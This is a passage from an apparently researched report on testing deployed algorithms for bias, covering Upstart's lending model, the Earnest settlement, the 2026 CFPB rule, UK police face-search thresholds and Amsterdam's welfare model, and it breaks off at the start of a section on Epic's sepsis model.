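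Upstart's method is the better way to find out which model is more accurate because, as with name-swap tests, comparing results on the same cases removes the variation that affects both. Relman Colfax replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter in business. Upstart had released its model knowing that performance would vary by more than the difference between the two models, so Relman Colfax thought a court might well find an alternative within that range good enough.

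That is a reasonable argument for accepting some loss, but the standard error is a poor way to decide how much, because it depends on the amount of testing as well as on the model. When the firm accounted for Upstart's practice of using at least 15 validation results instead of five, the permitted loss fell from 10 points to about 5. Model 2 still qualified, but with enough data almost any alternative would fail, even if its cost to the business stayed the same.

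A lender could instead set a limit in advance on the loss it would accept, in money or in predictive performance. Relman Colfax knew of institutions that did this. Some would accept an alternative if a standard performance measure fell by no more than 5%, the same decline they would tolerate in an existing model before rebuilding it. Upstart answered that, unlike a traditional bank, it relies on outside lenders and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. Its practice offers some support for this, since it will usually replace a model for an improvement of as little as one point, much less than the 4.8 points Model 2 would lose.

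Developers have already optimised the current model for the chosen measure, so alternatives will usually score a little worse. A lender that insists on equal performance, as Upstart does, may search for alternatives before every update and almost never adopt one. Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned that such testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart maintained that its stricter standard could still produce substantial improvements, but the monitor didn't verify this. Relman Colfax also conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

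Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and better testing before each update. It also developed a technique in which a second model detects disparities and helps the main model reduce them. Citing operating costs, it planned in most cases to use the technique only when a ratio fell below 0.80, and to use an older search method between 0.80 and 0.90. The final report contains no new measurement of the approval gap, so it doesn't show whether the gap narrowed.

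### Earnest and the alleged failure to test

Upstart tested its model but disagreed about the remedy. Massachusetts alleged that another lender, the student loan company Earnest Operations, had not tested properly and had failed to reduce the risk that its AI models would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in July 2025, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

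According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Earnest's lending process had three stages and used "knockout rules" that rejected some applicants early. Such a rule can matter more than the score, because a fairer scoring model doesn't help applicants who are rejected before they are scored. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations* reports that the state also alleged Earnest hadn't assessed its models for discriminatory effects, and that the state's investigation covered decisions by both staff and software.

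The settlement was an "assurance of discontinuance", which replaces a court order. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) notes that the settlement requires Earnest to maintain a detailed governance structure for its models. Earnest must also report regularly on its compliance, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025). Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true or how much testing would have been enough.

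### Disparate impact in lending after the 2026 rule

The legal reason for searching for alternatives has since weakened. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule, effective July 21, changing Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The agency's summary, reproduced in Congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), describes the changes as clarifying lenders' obligations under the Act.

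The CFPB has for the first time taken the position that the Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the CFPB reads the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics as not covering the effects of an action. The rule also carries out presidential orders on fair lending.

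The ban on intentional discrimination remains, so lenders still have a federal reason to look for proxies. The rule also leaves the Fair Housing Act unchanged, which covers mortgages and other home-related loans and, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, allows disparate-impact claims. The biggest change is therefore for personal, car and student loans. A lender that found a gap like Upstart's in its personal loans would no longer have a duty under Regulation B to look for a less discriminatory model.

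The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit to disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders can no longer use certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Upstart had proposed such a programme during the dispute, with lower rates for applicants selected partly by neighbourhood, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to take part.

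Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued to overturn the changes (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which had helped appoint Upstart's monitor, represents them with the National Consumer Law Center. Their suit is the second against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

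State law still gives some lenders a reason to test for disparate impact. Massachusetts based its case against Earnest partly on its own consumer protection law, which the CFPB can't rewrite. New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, but the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If courts accept that argument, it could also threaten searches like Relman Colfax's, which compare models by their effects on racial groups even though no model uses race as an input.

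## British police face search: a bias finding and the choice of threshold

British police could narrow a disparity in their face-search system by changing one setting, the decision threshold, whereas Upstart would have needed a new model to narrow its approval gap. The police raised the threshold in autumn 2024, after a test found more incorrect matches for images of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. A month later they reversed the change because searches were producing fewer leads.

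The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, provides the system, which runs on software from Cognitec. The system searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million police photographs of people in custody. Officers use it to identify someone in an image from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media post. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

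### How a search returns candidates

The software compares the face in the submitted image with every photograph it searches and gives each pair a similarity score. It then lists the highest-scoring photographs, leaving out any below the threshold. A trained operator reviews these photographs and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who checks it again and looks for other evidence.

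Among searches for people in the database, the true positive rate here is the share that list the right person as a candidate. When the person isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, so the false positive rate is the share of those searches that list at least one candidate.

A higher threshold removes wrong candidates, but it also removes some right ones, because two photographs of the same person can differ in angle, light and expression.

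### What the laboratory measured

The main evidence is *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test report from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The Home Office made it public in December 2025. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets. These included custody-style portraits, phone and camera pictures, and selfies. It searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

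With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The next table gives the rates at five thresholds and applies them to an invented batch of 1,000 searches, in which 400 of the people are in the database and 600 are not.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Right person listed, of 400 | Only wrong people listed, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 368 | 0 |
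| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 390 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 396 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 398 | 79 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 399 | 196 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds six more people, but 15 more searches return only wrong matches. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds one more person, but 117 more searches return only wrong matches.

The false positives fell very unevenly on the groups.

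| False positive rate | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. It was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

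News reports highlighted the finding that, at a threshold of 0.80, false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about 5, but the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 57, which means many more images of Black women produce false positives. The ratio at 0.80 is also imprecise, because it divides by a rate close to zero. The rate for Black women at that threshold, 9.9%, is based on 60 women. The laboratory's standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 15%, and even the bottom of that range is far above the rate for white women.

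At a threshold of 0.90 there are no false positives, but the true positive rate then differs between ethnic groups. It is 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. The rate is 83.0% for Black men, so the search misses about one in six of those it should find.

False matches and missed matches harm different people. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match affects someone in the database, who may become a suspect, and doesn't directly affect the unknown person in the submitted image. A missed match may leave an offender unidentified and a victim's case unsolved.

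Who ends up on the lists also depends on whose images police submit. The laboratory recalculated the results at a threshold of 0.70, assuming the submitted images had the same demographic mix as arrests. Black women make up about 1% of arrests but would make up 9% of the incorrect top candidates. For Asian men the figures are 7% and 27%, and for white men 69% and 29%. White men would be the largest group of incorrect top candidates, even though the algorithm has the lowest error rate on their images.

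These rates don't carry over directly to the real database, which is about a hundred times larger and so gives a search many more chances to find a lookalike. If every comparison had the same small, independent chance of a false match, a false positive rate of 0.2% on 180,000 photographs would become about 19% on 19 million. Real comparisons aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. A sixth of the photographs in the test database are of Black women, but the share in the real one is probably much smaller, which could make the disparity smaller in practice.

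### The threshold goes up and comes down again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its order the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effect of the bias by race, age and sex.

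At 25,000 searches a month, the fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches return a possible match. Some of those would have led to real offenders, and police had good reason to worry about losing them. But the percentages also include searches that return only false positives, so a system that listed random strangers for every image would score 100%. To measure how many more offenders the higher threshold misses, the police could have run images from a few hundred solved cases at both settings and counted how often the known offender dropped off the list.

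The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. The Home Office states that, at the setting police use, the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of test searches where that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate, and at those thresholds the false positive rates differ clearly between groups. The Home Office document describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

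Ministers and police defend the searches by pointing to human review. The Home Office says that two people check every match, that results are treated as intelligence, not evidence, and that forces have reissued their training and guidance. If operators reliably reject wrong candidates, a biased list wastes their time but does little harm to the people on it. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

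The laboratory left human review out of its test, however, so its results don't measure how well this safeguard works. Reviewing matches is also harder than it sounds, because the wrong people the software selects are those who look most like the suspect. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how US police jailed a Tennessee grandmother for nearly six months based on a face-recognition result. The case concerned a fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

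Critics objected to the decision and to the secrecy around it. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in the week before publication, more than a year after the police chiefs did. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police (ICO, *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

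British public bodies have a legal duty to give "due regard" to equality when they make decisions. The duty doesn't set a maximum false positive rate, so the police chiefs had to judge how many extra wrong candidates to accept in exchange for a lead. They decided this after the complaints had arrived, using a measure of usefulness that couldn't distinguish right leads from wrong ones.

### How poor images turn into a bias problem

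Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 in the laboratory reduced the share of true matches found by only 7 percentage points, but a higher threshold in police use cut the number of searches that returned a possible match by three quarters. Part of the difference may be the removal of false matches, and part is probably due to image quality. The laboratory's pictures were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas a security camera may catch a small, blurred face from above. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality and that users may need to adjust the threshold.

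This is a robustness problem, and it can appear as bias in two ways. The first is uneven image quality. Suppose an algorithm finds the right person 98% of the time from a clear image and 70% of the time from a poor one, whatever the person's group. If 20% of group A's images are poor and 50% of group B's are, perhaps because local cameras are older or expose darker skin badly, the overall rates are 92.4% and 84.0%. A bias test on those images would show a gap of 8 points. Comparing the groups separately on clear images and on poor ones would show no gap, and the remedy would be better cameras.

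Differences in image quality probably explain little of the laboratory's result, because all the volunteers posed for the same kinds of picture. However, the same lighting can suit some faces better than others.

Poor images also widen the gap in false positives between groups through the choice of threshold, even when every group's images are equally bad. They lower the scores of true matches, so police lower the threshold to recover those matches. At lower thresholds, this algorithm produces many more false positives for Black women than for white men. With a system that handled blur better, police could have kept a higher threshold and had a smaller gap in false positives.

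The stored photographs can also be poor. Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate found a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. A more useful test would therefore repeat the searches with blurred, darkened and low-resolution copies, and report both error rates for each group at each quality level.

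### The replacement algorithm and the events of 2026

Much of the disparity may come from the software's age. The police version dates from 2020, and Cognitec says later versions are more accurate and much less biased. NIST's demographic tests of face recognition algorithms offer some support. Cognitec's false match rate was highest for West African women aged 65 and over, and for this group it fell from 1.9% with an algorithm submitted in 2018 to 0.5% with one submitted in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The newer algorithm still produced more false matches for some groups than for others. A false match rate normally covers single pairs of photographs, so these figures can't be compared with the laboratory's rates for whole searches.

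The Home Office chose a different developer, Idemia, in an open competition that took account of test performance. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the new algorithm on searches for the same volunteers. The algorithm's scores use a different scale. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981, the right person came first in every search and there were no false positives for any group.

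Outside that range, results again differed between demographic groups. At a threshold of 2010, chosen to give a false positive rate of 5% overall, that rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 41. At a threshold of 7727, chosen to give a true positive rate of 95%, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) described the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The test supports a narrower claim. The algorithm produced no false positives in roughly 590 searches using images of Black women who weren't in the database, but the true rate could still be about 0.5%, or higher because the searches reuse the same 60 women. The test also used clear pictures and a small database. Still, the new algorithm made no errors on images that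 caused many errors in the old one, which is strong evidence that it is better.

The new algorithm has been delayed. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to be in operation during 2026, but according to the November announcement, forces will roll it out "from next year". The old algorithm has therefore apparently stayed in use for more than two years after police chiefs learned of its bias.

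Essex Police, by contrast, paused its use of live face recognition, a different technology that scans passers-by, after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO's audits of five forces produced 107 recommendations, including checks on accuracy and bias, and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

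The government now plans a law requiring independent bias tests of police technology. It also plans a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a system if the force breaks the rules.

In 2024 the police already had a test and disagreed about how to act on it, so a requirement to test would not have settled the argument. The same choice will arise with the new algorithm. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia results, the Home Office says that the recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's evidence, but that policing can consider later changes "as a matter of operational policy". If poor images again produce too few leads, forces will have the same reason to ask for a lower threshold. The Home Office could prepare by setting an acceptance criterion before the rollout, such as a maximum false positive rate for the worst-affected group on images of the quality police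 actually submit, and by naming the person who must approve any exception.

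## Amsterdam's welfare model: bias tests before a live pilot

Unlike the British police, who learned of a bias in software they were already using, Amsterdam looked for bias in its model for screening welfare applications before using it. The city corrected the bias it found and in 2023 tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. In this pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and foreign nationals, the reverse of the original bias, and the city gave up the project.

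Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, selected welfare applications for investigation. An investigator could then demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, while the applicant waited longer for money. More than half of such investigations found nothing wrong, according to the city's figures.

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the method and notes that the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures. Such access is unusual, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency,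 reports that few independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems exist.

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful after the Dutch government, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud over six years. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. When Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, it wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases, and treat groups more equally than its caseworkers did.

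### A model trained on old investigations

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a score mainly by adding up a separate contribution from each variable. Staff can therefore see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised or lowered the score. The model used 15 variables, including previous benefits and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, a possible proxy for ethnicity. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

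The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, in which city staff had labelled each case as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. If staff had judged migrants more harshly, the model could reproduce that bias. The cases were also unusual, since staff had labelled more than half of them investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

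### Four measures of a wrongful flag

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model, where a positive result is a flag for investigation.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
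| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. Groups generally can't be equal on all the measures at once, so the city had to choose one. It chose the false positive share, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure put too much weight on the model's efficiency.

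A weakness of the false positive share is that it can be equal across groups even when people with nothing to investigate face a higher risk of being flagged in one group than in another. The published figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch ones counted as investigation-worthy. If the city had equalised the share at 15% of each group, non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would have faced a 37% chance of a flag, compared with 28% for Dutch applicants in the same position.

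### Reweighting the training data

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women, according to an MIT Technology Review article that the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

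The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. In the standard version of this method, by Kamiran and Calders, every case keeps its label but counts for more or less during training. Holistic AI's *Reweighing* gives the formula:

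weight = expected share of cases with this group and label ÷ observed share

The expected share is the share the data would contain if group and label were unrelated. For example, an invented set of 1,000 cases has 600 Western and 400 non-Western cases, and 500 of the 1,000 are labelled investigation-worthy.

| Group and label | Observed cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worthy | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
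| Western, not worthy | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worthy | 260 | 200 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 140 | 200 | 1.43 |

Before weighting, 40% of the Western cases and 65% of the non-Western ones are investigation-worthy. After weighting, both figures are 50%, so variables that only distinguish the two groups are less useful to the model. Amsterdam's developers adjusted their weights in the same directions as in the table.

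The method removes the original difference whether it came from prejudiced labels or from real differences between the cases. It also doesn't directly equalise false positives, so the developers had to test the retrained model to find out whether the method had worked.

The developers had corrected the model only for nationality. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap between full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often, and people without children. The city missed the effect on parents because its bias analysis didn't include whether applicants had children.

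### Approval from experts, refusal from the welfare panel

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed its effects on privacy and human rights.

The Participation Council, a panel of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, refused to support the experiment. After hearing the plans in late 2021, its members objected to variables such as year of birth, and the developers removed age and some other variables. In March 2022 the council still told the city to stop, because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%, which would be about 48 out of 1,600, and called the use of everyone's data disproportionate. However, the city was also looking for honest mistakes, which can lead to overpayment and debt too.

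Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, raised a more technical objection in early 2023. Equal results for migrants and for women wouldn't guarantee equal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. Most of these smaller groups would contain too few applicants to test.

### What happened in the pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, although the sources differ on the exact months. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone in another department made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model hadn't flagged.

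The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Who or what selected the applications | More often wrongly flagged, by sex | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| Original model, before the pilot | Men | Non-Dutch |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Men | Roughly equal |
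| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women | Dutch |

The journalists found that the model also did badly at its main task. It led to more investigations than the caseworkers' method, and the flagged applications were hardly more likely to need one. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive.

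The two accounts can't both be right if they use the same baseline, because more flags with the same success rate must mean more false positives. Lighthouse Reports' version is better supported because it rests on counts the city supplied, while the city's summary gives no figures. Either way, the comparison with caseworkers is doubtful. The MIT Technology Review article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening and that the city could therefore no longer compare the two for bias.

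Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city's stated reason was that it could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. Certainty is unworkable as an acceptance criterion because no sample of applications can prove that a gap between groups is exactly zero. The team could have tested the model against a set limit, such as no group's false positive share being more than a fifth above another's, and the council could have debated whether that limit was acceptable.

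### Why the bias may have changed direction

A small sample is one possible explanation. Lighthouse Reports' written method gives no confidence interval for the 22% difference, and the reliability of that difference depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the difference would be about 22%, but z would be only 1.4, so chance could easily explain it. With 160 men and 195 women, z would be 2.1, just past the usual cut-off for statistical significance. In the first case, the city would have needed about 6,100 applications for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. At the pilot's pace, De Koning's extra year would have brought the total to between 5,400 and 8,000.

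The applicants may also have changed. The earlier test used applications from the second year of the Covid pandemic, and the pilot used applications from 2023. The city's chosen measure is sensitive to such a change because:

false positive share = share with nothing to investigate × false positive rate

A model with a 20% false positive rate for both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would wrongly flag 12% of each group if 60% of each group had nothing to investigate. If the next year's Dutch applicants made fewer mistakes, so that 75% of them had nothing to investigate, the model would wrongly flag 15% of them. Dutch applicants would then do 25% worse on the city's measure, although an applicant with nothing to investigate would still have a 20% chance of being flagged. The published accounts don't establish that this happened in Amsterdam, but a bias test that also compared false positive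 rates could have detected it.

The reweighting may have overcorrected. If the original bias against migrants was weaker among the 2023 applicants, a correction strong enough for the earlier data would have pushed the results too far the other way. This explains the reversal by nationality better than the reversal by sex, because the developers hadn't tried to correct for bias by sex.

The threshold was probably also too low, as Lighthouse Reports suggests. About half the cases in the model's training data were positive. If only 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9%. That would explain the surge in investigations, which the city could have fixed by raising the threshold. The low threshold alone wouldn't explain why the bias between groups reversed.

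Finally, the investigators may have contributed. A flag counts as wrong only if an investigator clears the applicant. If investigators cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily, those groups would have more recorded false positives however they were selected. The caseworkers and the pilot both showed this pattern, but the original model didn't, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### What a bias test takes for granted

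Every measure in the Amsterdam tests depends on the investigators' conclusions being correct. In the published figures, the original model correctly flagged about 35% of non-Dutch applicants, according to those conclusions. If one in ten of those conclusions was wrong, because staff had upheld a suspicion they would have dropped for a Dutch applicant, the model wrongly flagged 21.2% of non-Dutch applicants, not 17.7%. The bias test would have missed the difference because it would have counted those mistakes as correct flags.

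A test can also miss a bias when the labels are accurate but measure the wrong thing. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its users treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with patients' actual health and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

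The reason was that Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them at the same level of illness. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $10,000 of care a year and the other, who struggles to get appointments, receives $7,000. If the cut-off for extra help is $9,000, an algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will select only the first patient. A bias test that compared predicted with actual costs would show no error for either patient.

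Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They could calculate this only because they had a separate measure of health to compare with the scores.

Amsterdam had no such independent measure. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the city's main aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, since recipients must repay benefits they weren't entitled to. The model instead predicted whether staff would consider an application worth investigating. The city could have checked the labels by having two investigators judge the same cases without seeing names or nationalities. It could also have investigated a random sample of unflagged applications to find errors that caseworkers overlooked, though this would have subjected more innocent people to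 the intrusion the city wanted to reduce.

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unfair policy. They want auditors to ask who chose the objective, what the alternatives were, and whether the people affected could contest it. In Amsterdam, the welfare panel did contest the objective, but the city went ahead anyway. De Zwart suggested searching instead for people who are entitled to assistance but haven't applied. A false positive from that model might mean an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit.

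### A successful test or a mistaken aim

On a favourable reading, the pilot worked, because the city tried the model on a limited number of people, found that it might be unfair and wasn't clearly useful, and stopped before making it permanent. The tests before the pilot had suggested the opposite, so without a live trial the city might have adopted the model. The public register still includes the earlier claim that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process. It lists the model as out of use but doesn't give the pilot's results.

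Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was less satisfied with the decision because it returned applicants to caseworkers who also had a measured bias. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people should hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. This is a fair criticism of the bias finding, but the model was also no better at finding errors.

The project's opponents thought the city should never have reached the pilot. De Zwart thought it had used every recommended tool on a fundamentally bad idea, and the welfare panel had predicted the discrimination. Amnesty International now wants governments to ban risk-profiling algorithms in the public sector and to stop using them until a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit would allow welfare profiling, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics.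 The researcher Hilde Weerts finds the question of a ban difficult, and argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that completely preventing discrimination is almost impossible and that preventing fraud in the first place might be better.

The pilot's results support stopping this model more strongly than they support banning all such models. A larger trial with a higher threshold might have produced a fairer and more accurate system. But it couldn't have resolved the panel's objection that searching everyone's data for a small number of wrongful claims was disproportionate. That objection was a judgement about the model's purpose, and the city could have settled it in 2022, before it worked on the model for another year.

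Amsterdam has since ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants. It also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

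## The Epic sepsis model: performance outside the place of development

Amsterdam's model behaved differently on live applications than in tests on the city's own past applications. The difference can be larger when a developer builds a model in one place and sells it in another. The best-documented example is a sepsis warning model made by Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when University of Michigan researchers found in 2021 that it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital.

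### What the model predicts

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, so hospitals want as much warning as possible. Epic's first model, released in 2018, combines vital signs, laboratory results, medication and other entries in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. The score is the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Each hospital chooses the threshold that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

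Epic developed the model on data from three health systems and supplied it with its record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The software already held the data the model needed, so a hospital could use the model without buying and connecting a separate product.

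Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's documentation listed an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three patients with sepsis score 12, 7 and 3, and four patients without it score 8, 5, 2 and 1, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

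A hospital can't work out from an AUROC how many alerts a ward should expect. For that, it needs the model's sensitivity and the share of alerts that are correct, both measured at the hospital's own threshold. Sensitivity is the medical name for the true positive rate, which here is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags.

### The Michigan validation

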